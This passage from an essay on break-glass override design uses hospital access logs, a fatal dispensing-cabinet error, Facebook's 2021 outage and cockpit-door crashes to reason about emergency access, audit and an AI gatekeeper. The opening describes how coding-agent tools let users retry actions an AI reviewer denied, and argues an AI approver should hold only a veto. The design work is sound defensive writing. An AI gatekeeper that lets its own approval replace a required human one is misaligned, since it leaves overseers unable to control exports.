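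OpenAI's procedure for overriding a denial is close to what the hospital needs. The user opens a list of recent denials and approves one retry of one exact action. The approval doesn't cover similar actions. Codex passes it to the reviewer as a message from the host program, so text in the conversation can't imitate it. The reviewer then evaluates the action again, and can still refuse it if the policy bars users from overriding that kind of denial. In Claude Code, a user can also pick a blocked action from a list and mark it for another try.

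Critics object to giving a language model this job at all. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, remains unconvinced by protections that depend on AI, because they may not give the same answer every time. Trębacz and colleagues accept this and don't expect such systems ever to offer firm guarantees, but they argue that a sandbox can't tell whether the user wanted a deletion. Each side is right about part of the problem, and Codex combines the two approaches by setting fixed limits on what the agent can reach and using a model to judge the exceptions.

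The hospital could divide the work similarly by giving its approver only a veto. The monitor would still require a valid token for every export, and the approver could refuse a command or question the director but could never replace her approval. If it missed 17% of overreaching commands, those would still have to pass the monitor. But if its approval replaced the duty manager's, an export that nobody had asked for could leave the hospital on the basis of a vague sentence.

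## Detecting an override that is too easy to use

A monitor that requires a token protects little if staff can click past it whenever they like. An override can become this easy to use without anyone intending it. Suppose a hospital secretary has to send records to an insurer, but her permissions cover only the patients on her own ward. Asking an administrator to extend them may take weeks, while declaring an exception takes seconds, so she declares one. Nobody objects, and after a month she no longer reads the warning. Programmers take a similar shortcut when they start a coding agent in the mode that skips its checks.

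Routine exceptions also make improper ones harder to find. Suppose staff declare 500 exceptions a month, 20 of them to snoop. A reviewer with time to read 500 entries will see all 20. If routine work raises the total to 50,000 and the reviewer still reads 500, chosen at random, the chance of missing all 20 is about 82% (0.99²⁰).

### Exceptions in Norwegian hospitals

Record systems in Norwegian hospitals generally offer two exceptions. One is for emergencies, and under national guidance hospitals should follow up every use of it. The other is for lawful, ordinary access that the permissions don't cover.

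Røstad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the access logs of a hospital system that relied heavily on exceptions. They found the exceptions "too frequent and widespread to be considered exceptions". Auditing the log for misuse was infeasible because it was so large and so many of the reasons in it were uninformative. The informative reasons still pointed to needs that the ordinary permissions should have covered.

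*Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal* (Hystad, 2014), a Norwegian master's thesis on access to patient records, gives figures from Røstad's later doctoral work on eight hospitals in central Norway. In one month, staff used the general exception 54,096 times, which was 17% of all look-ups. They used the emergency exception 67 times, about once for every 800 general exceptions.

The share of records that staff open by exception can be much higher than the share of look-ups that are exceptions. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* (Yeng, Nweke and colleagues, 2021) cites a Norwegian study in which about 45% of users authorised their own access, and about half of 100,000 patient records were opened this way. A record counts towards that half after a single exception. If 17% of look-ups were exceptions, spread at random, a record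 that staff opened four times would have a 53% chance of at least one.

Hystad also obtained two months of logs from Sørlandet Hospital in southern Norway, for August and September 2013. Staff there declared 33,577 exceptions and gave these reasons:

| Reason | Exceptions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Internal control or quality assurance | 10,031 | 30% |
| Enquiry from the patient's clinician | 6,733 | 20% |
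| Follow-up work | 4,844 | 14% |
| Documents for public bodies, legal bodies and insurers | 4,375 | 13% |
| Enquiry from the patient | 3,091 | 9% |
| Emergency | 180 | 0.5% |
| Other | 4,323 | 13% |

Most of these exceptions are for office work that a hospital can foresee. Secretaries averaged about 20 each over the two months, compared with fewer than 8 for senior doctors. The hospital had nearly 600 secretaries, so they accounted for roughly a third of the total.

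The reasons staff choose may be wrong. In Hystad's survey, staff said one of their main problems with the system was that it was easy to choose the wrong reason, which ranked just behind the shortage of suitable ones. He also cites a study at Rikshospitalet in Oslo, where a third of the people who declared the most exceptions did not consciously choose among the reasons on offer. Researchers there interviewed 17 heavy users, and about half called the exceptions irritating while the other half said that one gets used to them.

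### Five years of logs in Porto

*Log Analysis of Human Computer Interactions Regarding Break The Glass Accesses*, by Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues, compares logs from the Porto hospital before and after May 2009, when the hospital began showing a break-glass warning before genetic reports. "Outsiders" here means staff who were not in the group authorised to read the reports.

| | November 2007 to April 2009 | May 2009 to December 2012 |
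|---|---|---|
| Reads by the authorised group | 159 | 567 |
| Reads by outsiders | 842 | 3,071 |
| Attempts that outsiders abandoned | None | 2,537 |
| Outsiders' share of completed reads | 84% | 84% |

Outsiders made the same share of completed reads after the warning as before it. The warning may still have reduced their reading, because the number of genetic reports in the system rose from 2,875 to 7,774 while outsiders' completed reads rose only from about 47 to 70 a month.

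Ferreira and colleagues count the abandoned attempts, 45% of all attempts by outsiders, as access that the warning prevented. This probably overstates the warning's effect, because users may still have been mistaking it for a software error, a problem Farinha and colleagues had suspected. In 93% of the abandoned attempts, the user closed the browser instead of pressing the decline button.

The reasons given suggest that many of the overrides came from badly drawn permissions. Outsiders chose urgency as the reason in 40% of their overrides, and in 27% they said that they belonged, or should belong, to the authorised group. They wrote their own reason in the remaining 33%, and in about half of those they said that they were the patient's doctor and had ordered the test. A doctor who orders a test will want to read the result, but the system classed these doctors as outsiders.

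Three people made 394 of the overrides, or 13%, and each nearly always gave the same reason. One chose urgency 134 times out of 137. Another claimed to belong to the authorised group all 131 times. The third typed the same statement, about having ordered the test, 124 times out of 126. Their habits hardly changed in almost four years. Either the second person did belong to the group and the hospital's list was wrong all that time, or the claims were false and nobody stopped them. Ferreira and colleagues could not tell from the logs which was true.

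### The dispensing cabinet at Vanderbilt

On 26 December 2017, a doctor at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, Tennessee, ordered the sedative Versed for Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient who was anxious about a scan. RaDonda Vaught, a nurse, went to fetch it from an automated dispensing cabinet, which normally releases only the drugs a pharmacist has approved for the patient. An override gives access to more drugs when the patient can't wait for the pharmacist's approval.

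Federal inspectors and state investigators later found that Vaught typed "VE" and did not find Versed, because the cabinet listed drugs by their generic names and Versed's is midazolam. She used the override, typed "VE" again and took vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing. Vecuronium came as a powder that she had to mix with liquid, whereas Versed comes as a liquid, and the vial's cap warned that the drug causes paralysis. She injected it and left Murphey unmonitored, and Murphey died the next day.

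The cabinet checked Vaught's identity when she logged in. It did not check whether there was an emergency or whether the drug she was taking matched the doctor's order, which a pharmacist had already approved. Murphey needed something to calm her before a scan, and the override gave access to one of the most dangerous drugs in the hospital.

Vaught told the Tennessee Board of Nursing in 2021 that nurses at Vanderbilt used overrides every day and could not get even a bag of fluids without one. The hospital was replacing its record system at the time, and she said it had told nurses to use overrides to get around the resulting delays. She said Murphey's care alone had required at least 20 overrides in three days. Vanderbilt's medication safety officer testified at her trial that the hospital had fixed the cabinets' technical problems weeks before the error. Both accounts could be true, because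 nurses may have kept using overrides out of habit after the repair. Comparing the number of overrides per 1,000 withdrawals before and after the repair would show whether the habit persisted.

Vanderbilt dismissed Vaught within weeks but did not report the fatal error to the state, although the law required it to. An anonymous complaint led the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the federal agency that runs public health insurance, to inspect the hospital in autumn 2018. Its inspectors found that the hospital's failures had put patients in immediate jeopardy, and the hospital had to submit a plan to correct those failures.

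Prosecutors charged only Vaught. They argued that she had ignored a series of warnings that a careful nurse would have noticed. The defence argued that she had made an honest mistake, which she reported at once, in a hospital whose systems had also failed. A state investigator testified that the state's inquiry had found that Vanderbilt bore heavy responsibility. In March 2022 the jury acquitted Vaught of reckless homicide but convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult. The judge sentenced her to three years' probation. The American Nurses Association objected that prosecuting such errors would discourage nurses from reporting them.

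The jury had to decide whether Vaught fell far below the standard of a careful nurse, and the evidence about the vial supports its verdict. But a hospital that designs an override has to plan for hurried or distracted nurses, and dismissing one nurse doesn't change the cabinet. If nurses needed an override even for a bag of fluids, they could no longer take it as a sign that they were doing something unusual.

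The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a US non-profit that collects reports of drug errors, advises hospitals to limit the list of drugs an override can release, review that list periodically, require a doctor's order even for an override, and monitor whether overrides were appropriate. It also recommends that cabinets require at least five letters when someone searches for a drug by name. Typing five letters of "Versed" would not have brought up vecuronium. A rule that compared the drug with the order would have covered more cases, because it doesn't depend on how the nurse searches.

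### What to measure

Four figures help a hospital detect an override that has become too easy. They are more useful together than separately.

| Measure | Calculation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 1,000 × overrides ÷ requests | About 170 in the eight Norwegian hospitals |
| Concentration | Share of overrides by the heaviest users or units | 13% by three people in Porto |
| Identical reasons | Share of a person's overrides that give her usual reason | 98% to 100% for those three |
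| Necessity | Share of a random sample that a reviewer judges necessary | About 60% for drug alerts in one US study |

Override frequency needs to be measured as a rate, because a raw count rises when the hospital treats more patients, as Porto's count did when it stored more reports. Emergency overrides also need a separate rate. In the Norwegian hospitals, they made up about 0.2 of every 1,000 look-ups, so if they had doubled, the overall rate of 170 per 1,000 would have barely changed.

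A concentration of exceptions in a few people is informative only if their colleagues do the same work. If every secretary in a unit declares about 20 exceptions, the unit probably lacks a permission it needs. If one declares 200 while her colleagues declare 20, the hospital should ask what she does differently. She may be snooping, or she may answer all the insurers' letters.

Identical reasons are ambiguous in the same way. The doctor who typed one sentence 124 times may have told the truth every time. Still, the hospital learned nothing new from roughly the last 120 entries, and it could have checked the claim against its own list of who ordered each test.

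Only the share of overrides judged necessary separates justified overrides from careless ones, and it takes the most work to obtain because somebody has to examine the cases. The best-known data come from drug alerts, the warnings that prescribing software gives about allergies or dangerous combinations. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of them. *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (Nanji, Seger and colleagues, 2018) found that clinicians overrode about 73% of the alerts studied and that about 60% of the overrides were appropriate. At those rates, clinicians would override about 730 of every 1,000 alerts, about 440 of them appropriately and 290 inappropriately.

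The hospital needed both counts to decide what to do. The 440 justified overrides mean that the software gives many useless warnings. Those warnings may have led to the 290 unjustified overrides by causing the same fatigue that affects people who approve an agent's commands. If so, punishing clinicians for the 290 without removing the useless warnings would leave the cause in place.

Reviewers have to judge each override by what the clinician knew at the time. A doctor who opens a record to check for an allergy and finds none still needed to look. The sample also has to be random, because reviewing only cases that drew complaints will make the override look worse than it is. If a reviewer examines 100 random overrides and judges 60 necessary, the true share of necessary overrides probably lies between 50% and 70%, which is precise enough to decide whether the permissions need work.

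### When the permissions are wrong

Bad rules can produce a high override rate even when staff are honest. If staff make 10,000 legitimate requests a day and the ordinary permissions wrongly reject 5% of them, there will be 500 overrides a day without any misconduct. These overrides reveal false rejections that the permissions were already making.

A hospital can test this explanation by checking whether its own systems could have predicted that the doctor would need access. They could have if she had ordered the test or had an appointment with the patient that morning, but not if the patient was an unconscious stranger who arrived by ambulance. If most overrides were predictable, the permissions are mainly at fault.

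A low exception rate does not prove good control either, because wider permissions reduce the number of exceptions by letting people in without declaring one. Some snooping may then continue as ordinary access and no longer appear in the exception log. When Sørlandet Hospital changed its access rules in 2012, users complained that they had to declare too many exceptions. According to Hystad, the hospital then granted wider permissions than it had originally wanted. Riksrevisjonen, Norway's national audit office, examined four hospital trusts and found that employees had access to more health information than their work required. The trusts did not systematically check that access.

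A hospital should therefore track both the override rate and the number of records an average employee can open without an override. If fixing the permissions lowers the override rate and barely raises the number of accessible records, the new rules fit the work better. If that number jumps, the hospital has only replaced excessive overrides with overly broad access.

### Repairing permissions or adding friction

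The logs are good evidence for repairing ordinary permissions first. In Porto, a rule that let doctors read the results of tests they had ordered could have removed up to 17% of the overrides, if what those doctors typed was true. Correcting the list of authorised staff could have removed up to another 27%. Røstad's doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), concludes more generally that permissions should follow the course of a patient's care. A referral or a planned check-up would then open the record to the people involved.

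There is less evidence that such repairs succeed. *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems*, which compares two permission schemes in a simulated hospital, predicts that basing access on treatment decisions would save staff considerable time and probably make the exception log more manageable. Sørlandet introduced such a scheme in October 2012, but its staff still declared more than 16,000 exceptions a month the following year. Hystad has no figures from before the change, so the total may have fallen, but it was still far too large to review case by case.

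The difficulty may be partly that the hospital improved the list of reasons more than it fixed the permissions. Røstad had proposed six new reasons for the menu, and the system at Sørlandet included four. A better menu makes the log more informative, but a secretary still has to use the exception for everyday work. Some of the staff in Hystad's survey wanted a single standard reason for every look-up, which would save them time, but reviewers would then learn nothing from the reasons.

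Repairs would also make friction more useful. In the example of 50,000 exceptions, suppose that new permissions remove 45,000 of the proper ones. A reviewer who reads 500 of the remaining 5,000 would have an 88% chance of finding at least one of the 20 improper entries, up from 18%. The hospital could also ask more of staff each time they declare an exception, because they would do so a tenth as often.

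Typed reasons are the easiest form of friction to add. They can achieve little when a person can enter the same words every time, as the third heavy user in Porto did, and the system there even accepted a few blank answers. They seem to work better when colleagues will see them. Meeker, Linder and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*. Doctors who prescribed an antibiotic that the patient probably didn't need had to type a justification, which then appeared in the patient's record. Over 18 months, their rate of these prescriptions fell from 23% to 5%, while the control group's fell from 24% to 13%. The typed reason therefore accounts for about 7 percentage points of the drop. A hospital shouldn't expect the same effect on record access, because a doctor deciding on an antibiotic usually has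 a harmless alternative, while a doctor who needs a record may not.

A second person's approval takes more staff time and may add little if the approver knows what answer the first person expects. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021) observed nurses giving more than 5,000 doses of medicine to children in hospital. Their usual double-check, in which the second nurse already knew the first one's result, led to no fewer errors than a single check. Nurses rarely did independent checks, so the study provides little evidence of how well those work. For an override, the second person should see the request and the patient's details before hearing why a colleague thinks it is fine.

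A short delay gives people time to reconsider but doesn't make them do so. A ten-second wait on each of the 54,096 exceptions in the Norwegian hospitals would have taken about 150 hours of staff time in a month, nearly all of it from people doing ordinary work. Delay is easier to justify before an export, which is rarely urgent.

The main objection to this friction is that it delays care, and a randomised trial supports that objection. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010), in *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction*, tested an alert that clinicians could hardly ever override. It blocked orders combining the blood thinner warfarin with an antibiotic that can dangerously strengthen its effect. Clinicians dropped the order after 57% of these alerts, compared with about 14% in the control group. By that measure the block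 worked very well, but the researchers ended the trial early because it had delayed treatment that four patients needed.

Friction can also stop people from asking at all. Hystad cites a survey in which 5.1% of respondents had at least once avoided reading information they should have read, because the log would record it. In another, 14.7% agreed at least partly that the thought of the log had stopped them from reading something they needed for their work. The same surveys found that 13.6% to 17.6% had read confidential information without a professional reason, so a hospital can't simply drop the logging. But it can tell staff which overrides it considers normal. Some of Hystad's respondents said that declaring an exception made them feel they were doing something illegal, even though the system required it for their work.

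Staff who find the official route too slow may borrow a colleague's login instead. Riksrevisjonen found employees doing this in two of the four trusts it examined. Medical Xpress' *A majority of medical professionals improperly share log-in credentials to EMRs* (2017) reports a survey in which most medical staff had opened a record system with a password a colleague had improperly shared, and links this to strict rules that make information hard to get. Borrowed logins would lower the hospital's override rate, but the log would show the wrong person's name. If the rate falls suddenly after the hospital adds a new step, it should check whether individual accounts have started being used on two wards at once before it credits the new step.

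## Making sure an override works in an emergency

An override can also fail when nobody is misusing it. The gate may stay shut even though the authorised person is present and gives a proper order. Something the override depends on may have stopped working, or someone else with authority may be keeping the gate closed.

### Facebook's outage of October 2021

On 4 October 2021, Facebook's services went offline for about six hours, according to *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* (Richard, 2022). Facebook (2021) reported the next day that a command meant to assess the capacity of its backbone, the network that links its data centres, had cut every connection in it during routine maintenance. An audit tool should have blocked the command, but a bug in the tool let it through. Johnny Young, a cybersecurity expert emeritus at IBM, told *Communications of the ACM* it was alarming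 that the tool could be a single point of failure.

The loss of the backbone then caused a second failure. Facebook's smaller sites run its DNS servers, which translate names such as facebook.com into numerical addresses. If a site can't reach the data centres, its DNS servers stop advertising their location to the internet, because the site probably has a bad connection. This time no site could reach the data centres, so all the DNS servers stopped advertising and nobody could find them, even though they still worked.

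Facebook's engineers had the authority to repair the network, but they had trouble reaching it:

| What the engineers needed | What stood in the way |
|---|---|
| The usual remote access to the data centres | It depended on the networks that had failed |
| Internal tools for investigating outages | The loss of DNS broke many of them |
| The out-of-band network, a separate route for managing equipment | It was down too, and Facebook doesn't explain why |
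| Entry to the data centres | Strict physical security, which took extra time to clear |
| Changes to the routers and other hardware | Facebook had made them hard to modify, even for someone in the room |

Facebook argues that much better security on ordinary days is worth a slower recovery. That is a reasonable defence of the last two rows, since a data centre that is hard to enter also keeps out intruders. It doesn't apply to the first three, because repair tools that stop working when DNS fails are no harder for an intruder to use on an ordinary day. Facebook doesn't say how much time each obstacle added, so we can't tell how much of the delay its security measures caused.

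After restoring the backbone, the engineers still couldn't switch everything on at once. Power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return of traffic could have overloaded electrical systems or caused new crashes. Facebook had practised bringing services back in "storm" drills, which take a service, a data centre or a whole region offline, and the restart went fairly smoothly. It had never run a drill that simulated losing the entire backbone.

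Press reports added that door badges had failed, and Snopes' *What Caused the October 2021 Facebook Outage?* (2021) says that this locked employees out of their offices. Facebook's report doesn't mention badges. It describes a separate problem at its data centres, where security measures slowed entry. The badge story is plausible, since a badge reader that relies on a central server needs a network, but it isn't evidence that failed badges delayed the repair.

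### The cockpit door on Germanwings flight 9525

On 24 March 2015, an Airbus A320 was flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf when the captain left the cockpit. The co-pilot, who had a mental disorder with psychotic symptoms that he had not disclosed to his employer, deliberately put the plane into a descent and kept the door locked. It crashed in the French Alps less than eleven minutes after the captain went out, and all 150 people on board died. France's air accident investigation authority, the BEA, explains in its final report why nobody could get back in. According to BEA's *Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone* (2016), the door worked like this:

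1. A crew member outside enters the normal code, and a buzzer sounds in the cockpit for one second. The pilots can check a camera and unlock the door. If they do nothing, it stays locked.
2. If the pilots may be incapacitated, the crew member can enter an emergency code. The buzzer then sounds for 15 seconds. If nobody in the cockpit responds, the door unlocks for five seconds.
3. A pilot in the cockpit can select "LOCK" at any time. This cancels the request and disables the keypad for five minutes, and the pilot can select it again.

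The emergency code therefore opens the door if nobody in the cockpit responds, but not if someone there refuses. BEA's timeline lists a single one-second buzzer about four minutes after the captain left, followed by interphone calls, knocking and violent blows on the door. The short buzzer matches an ordinary request, so it doesn't show whether anyone entered the emergency code. The co-pilot could have refused either kind of request.

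Regulators had given the cockpit priority after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A US team of aircraft designers, airline operators, pilots and flight attendants judged that the safety risks of a stronger door were small compared with the danger of an attacker getting in. International rules then required a door that resists forced entry and that either pilot can lock and unlock from their seat. The emergency code was meant for getting into the cockpit when a pilot had collapsed. BEA finds that the rule-makers assumed the threat would come from outside the cockpit and never fully considered one from inside it.

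### Ranking two authorities in advance

The captain commanded the aircraft, but the co-pilot at the controls could decide who entered the cockpit. Both were who they claimed to be and both were authorised, so a better identity check would not have settled which of them should control the door. The designers had to decide that beforehand, and they gave final control to whoever was in the cockpit.

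Suppose a person outside enters a valid emergency code and a person inside refuses. Let *p*ₒ be the probability that the person outside is an attacker, or is acting under an attacker's threats, and *H*ₒ the harm of letting that person in. Let *p*ᵢ be the probability that the person inside intends to crash the plane, and *H*ᵢ the harm of keeping everyone else out. If the other mistakes cost little by comparison, the inside should win when

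*p*ₒ*H*ₒ > *p*ᵢ*H*ᵢ.

Nobody has good figures for these probabilities. BEA still considered an attack from outside the cockpit the greater risk, so it did not recommend changing the door. But the risk from inside was already real before 2015. BEA's search of accident records found a flight of the Mozambican airline LAM that crashed in Namibia in November 2013, killing 33 people. The captain, alone in the cockpit, had selected a descent to the ground while someone knocked and called to get in.

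BEA considered three ways to let a pilot back in despite a refusal: a fingerprint reader, a key that the departing pilot would carry, and moving the reinforced door behind the lavatory. It concluded that each would weaken security or add cost with little or no security benefit. The fingerprint reader and the key would let the pilot outside overrule the person inside, so an attacker could try to force the captain to open the door. Moving the door is more promising because a pilot who never leaves the secure area doesn't have to ask to come back, but passengers would lose a lavatory. A task force set up by the German transport ministry wanted manufacturers to examine this option for new aircraft but advised against changing the locks in the short term.

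A hospital can face the same conflict on the ground. Suppose a violent visitor is on a ward, and a security officer inside has locked its doors. A doctor outside says that a patient on the ward has stopped breathing, and orders the AI gatekeeper to let her in. Both have authority over the door, and the gatekeeper can't determine which danger is worse. If it weighs their arguments, it may side with the more persuasive speaker.

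The hospital could rule that the doctor's emergency order opens the door after 15 seconds unless the officer refuses. Unlike an aircraft in flight, a hospital can call on a third person to decide, so a refusal would go at once to the duty manager, who can look at the cameras and speak to both the doctor and the officer. If the manager doesn't answer within 30 seconds, the officer's refusal would stand, because he can see the visitor. Another hospital might reasonably let the doctor's order stand instead, but it has to make that choice before the incident.

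### What regulators changed

European regulators kept the ranking but tried to ensure that no pilot would be alone in the cockpit. Three days after the crash, EASA (2015), the European Union's aviation safety agency, issued a temporary recommendation that airlines keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit at all times or take equivalent measures. When one pilot stepped out, a flight attendant could step in and open the door if something went wrong.

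BEA thought that another person's presence might also deter a suicidal pilot, but it did not consider the rule a full solution. In some of the earlier crashes it lists, a pilot could not stop a colleague sitting beside him. Letting more people into the cockpit could create a security risk, and German unions for pilots and cabin crew suggested dropping the rule.

In July 2016, EASA let airlines decide whether to keep the two-person cockpit rule, based on their own risk assessments. The Swiss airline SWISS then ended the rule, according to 50SkyShades' *SWISS two-persons-in-the-cockpit rule to be abolished*. Australia's regulator also let airlines decide, as Flight Safety Foundation reports.

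*Technical report IN-001/2024* (2024), from Spain's Civil Aviation Accident and Incident Investigation Commission, describes a Lufthansa flight from Frankfurt to Seville on 17 February 2024. The co-pilot became severely incapacitated 36 seconds after the cockpit door closed behind the captain. The captain returned at 10:39, about seven minutes later, and requested entry with the normal code. When the door did not open, he assumed he had mistyped the code or the co-pilot was busy, and tried several more times. A flight attendant called the cockpit without success. The captain then entered the emergency code, and the co-pilot managed to open the door by hand before the timer ran out. The captain took control at 10:42 and landed safely in Madrid with all 205 people on board.

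For about ten minutes the plane had flown on autopilot with nobody fit to control it. Getting through the door took at most three or four of those minutes. For the rest, the captain didn't know anything was wrong and so had no reason to use the emergency route. A second person in the cockpit would have noticed almost at once.

The emergency code might not have worked, either. During the first 46 seconds, the co-pilot's involuntary movements changed several controls, including a weather radar switch on the central console. Dieter Scholz, a professor, notes in the margin of a copy of the Civil Aviation Accident and Incident Investigation Commission's report that the door switch is close by and that the co-pilot could have set it to "LOCK" by accident. This would have had the same effect as a deliberate refusal.

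The Spanish investigators made a safety recommendation to EASA about keeping a second authorised person in the cockpit. EASA's *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2026), issued on 18 May, reinstates the two-person rule as the agency's preferred approach. EASA now says experience with such policies shows no new risks that outweigh the danger of a pilot being locked out. It lists the United States, China and Japan among the places where the rule is mandatory. In Europe the rule remains advisory, and a national authority may accept an airline's alternative if the airline documents that the alternative is equally safe.

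The new advice is also more specific about the second person's job. She should operate the door until the pilot returns, stay out of the pilot's seat unless she is a qualified pilot, and know when to report a problem to the cabin. EASA advises airlines not to use senior cabin crew for this, since they may be needed in the cabin in an emergency. Any hospital that names a stand-in should likewise check whether she may be needed for her usual work in an emergency.

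### A route that doesn't need the gatekeeper

A hospital can find hidden dependencies by listing everything an override uses, then asking whether the override would still work without each item. The director's export needs power, a network, the login system, the staff register, the approval service, the reference monitor and two working telephones. If the staff register runs on the same servers as the AI gatekeeper, one fault could stop both the gatekeeper and the override.

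The most urgent needs should have a route that requires almost nothing on that list. A ward could keep a recent, read-only copy of its patients' medication and allergy lists on a battery-powered computer that works offline, and a nurse in charge could hold a mechanical key to the drug store. The computer and the key need their own protection against theft. The hospital also has to decide what each gate does when its power fails; the Airbus cockpit door, for example, unlocks but stays closed.

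### Reserve credentials

The reserve account, which the hospital keeps for times when the gatekeeper itself has failed, has to work without whatever is likely to fail. Microsoft gives detailed advice on such accounts for Entra ID, the service that many organisations use to manage staff logins:

- Create at least two accounts, and don't make them depend on another organisation's or system's login service.
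- Protect them with a hardware-backed or similar passkey, or a digital certificate, and choose a method that ordinary administrators' accounts don't use.
- Don't tie them to an employee's own phone.
- Keep the credentials in fireproof safes in separate places, and make sure that neither they nor the accounts expire through lack of use.
- Give the accounts their powers permanently, so that nobody has to activate them during the emergency.
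- Exclude them from any access policy that could block the login.
- Alert other administrators whenever someone uses one.

The advice about permanent powers is meant to prevent an organisation from locking itself out through its own caution. Suppose every administrator needs approval before using administrative powers, and the organisation hasn't named any approvers. Entra ID then lets administrators whose powers are already active approve requests. If no administrator has active powers, no one can approve a request, even though every administrator is genuine and the software is working as designed.

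If the accounts are excluded from access policies, a policy that admits only approved computers, for example, would no longer stop someone who had stolen the passkey. Microsoft accepts this risk because the policy might block the account in an emergency, when it is needed. The safe, the passkey and the alert have to protect the accounts instead, so an alert that nobody reads at night leaves a serious gap.

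Microsoft's main arrangement is a shared emergency account whose credentials several administrators can reach. It also allows individual emergency accounts, which make it clearer who acted. A hospital that chooses the shared account could keep each passkey in a safe, sealed in a numbered envelope, and have two people sign when they open it. It should also check that staff can reach the safe when the network is down, since the room may have an electronic lock that depends on the network.

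### Deputies and a person to call

Each override power needs a named holder and named deputies. If only the medical director can approve showing a locked address, no one at the hospital can approve it while she is on a plane. Her deputies should have their own credentials before an emergency, because otherwise someone will borrow hers.

The rules should also specify when authority passes to a deputy, such as after two unanswered calls in three minutes. The approval service has to make those calls itself, because otherwise an impostor could claim that the director isn't answering and steer the request to a deputy he expects to deceive more easily.

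When an AI gatekeeper refuses a request, its message should include a way to reach a person who can override the refusal. The Instagram user who has lost access to her old mailbox needs such a person. A help desk that can only send callers back to the assistant doesn't meet that need, however quickly it answers. The hospital should measure the time until the caller reaches someone who can verify her and act. The staff member who does this needs a telephone line and tools that don't pass through the assistant.

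### Timed drills

Microsoft's *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts* warns that an organisation that never tests its emergency accounts may discover in a crisis that the credentials have expired, the accounts have been disabled or the alerts don't work. The Entra guidance calls for a test at least every 90 days and after relevant staff changes. Staff should log in and carry out an administrative task, because a successful login doesn't prove that the account still has its permissions. They should also confirm that the alert arrives, update the list of people allowed to use the account, and tell the security team beforehand so that nobody mistakes the drill for an attack.

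A drill should run from the refusal until the doctor has the information she needs. If she spends two minutes retrying, as the Lufthansa captain did, then four reaching a deputy, five fetching the passkey and two logging in, the whole process takes thirteen minutes. That may be fine for a transplant file, but it is far too slow for an allergy list. The hospital could save the first two minutes by telling staff to use the emergency route after one failed retry. The ward would still need its offline copy of the allergy list, because no improvement to the passkey procedure will make it fast enough.

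Facebook's experience suggests that some drills should remove everything at once, including the tools staff would use for the repair. But drills are better at finding faults than at proving reliability. If a hospital passes twelve quarterly drills, the true failure rate could still be as high as 22%, because a system that fails that often would pass all twelve about 5% of the time (0.78¹²).

### How many approvers to name

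Requiring a second person makes an override harder to misuse and also harder to use. Suppose each approver is reachable with probability *a*, independently of the others. If an order needs *k* approvals from a list of *n* people, the chance that enough of them are reachable is

P = Σ C(*n*, *j*) *a*ʲ (1 − *a*)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from *j* = *k* to *n*,

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* people from *n*. With *a* = 0.95, the three common rules give:

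- Both of two: 0.95² = 90.3%.
- Either of two: 1 − 0.05² = 99.8%.
- Any two of three: 0.95³ + 3 × 0.95² × 0.05 = 99.3%.

The rule that requires approval from both of two people would fail in about 98 of 1,000 emergencies. Adding a third approver, while still requiring only two approvals, would cut that to about 7.

The extra name also gives an impostor another person to deceive. Suppose each approver, when reachable, would wrongly approve 5% of impostors' orders, again independently. An impostor who can ask everyone on the list would succeed 0.25% of the time if both of two approvers must agree, 9.75% if either of two is enough, and about 0.7% if any two of three must agree. For an export that can't wait until morning, two of three is usually the best of these rules. It makes deception somewhat more likely than requiring both of two, but it removes more than nine-tenths of the failures.

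These figures assume that the approvers are unreachable for separate reasons, such as one being asleep while another is driving. But a regional outage caused by a flood or a failed telephone network can cut off everyone on the list at once. Suppose such outages make every approver unreachable 1% of the time, and each approver is still reachable 95% of the time overall. Each is then reachable about 96% of the time when there is no outage.

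| Rule | Independent absences | With a shared outage 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both of two | 90.3% | 91.2% |
| Either of two | 99.8% | 98.8% |
| Any two of three | 99.3% | 98.5% |

The rule requiring both people does slightly better, because more of their absences now overlap. Failures become nearly five times as common under the rule that accepts either person, and about twice as common under the rule that requires two of three. Adding more names to the list can't raise the success rate above 99%, since nobody answers during the outage.

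Even 99% is too optimistic if outages and emergencies tend to happen together. A flood fills the wards with patients and may also disable the systems that normally grant access. If 20 of every 100 emergency orders came during such outages, remote approvers could handle at most 80 of the 100, however many approvers were on the list.

The hospital therefore needs to choose approvers so that no single failure makes all of them unavailable. One could be a manager on the premises, whom a doctor can reach on foot. For a device used to log in to an emergency account, Microsoft recommends two network paths with no common cause of failure, such as a building's wireless network and a mobile network. The hospital should test whether its two paths are separate, because a long power cut could disable both, and Facebook lost its main and out-of-band networks at the same time.

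The rules must also cover an emergency in which no approver answers. An export should still wait for approval, but the treating doctor can read the essential facts to the other hospital over any working line.

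## Recording and reviewing overrides

A doctor who phones another hospital to read out a patient's allergies leaves no record unless she writes one. Overrides that pass through the gatekeeper are easier to record, but no one can later judge an override from just a name and a time. The hospital needs an audit trail that lets a reviewer reconstruct who ordered what, on what evidence, and what happened next.

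### What an entry has to contain

Suppose a patient complains that the hospital had no good reason to send his file to a transplant centre. The export happened four months ago, and the medical director doesn't remember it. The reviewer would need an entry like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Claimed identity | "The medical director", by telephone |
| Verified identity | The director's entry in the staff register |
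| Evidence checked | Valid signatures from her hardware key and the duty manager's |
| Exact order and reason | The export command, and the referral it was for |
| Scope | One file, one recipient, one use, within ten minutes |
| What the AI gatekeeper was shown | The call transcript, the hospital's instructions and the record's warnings |
| Decision and version | "Second approval needed", with the versions of the model and the rules |
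| Action taken | Version 7 of the file sent at 2:06 |
| Result | The centre's system confirmed receipt |

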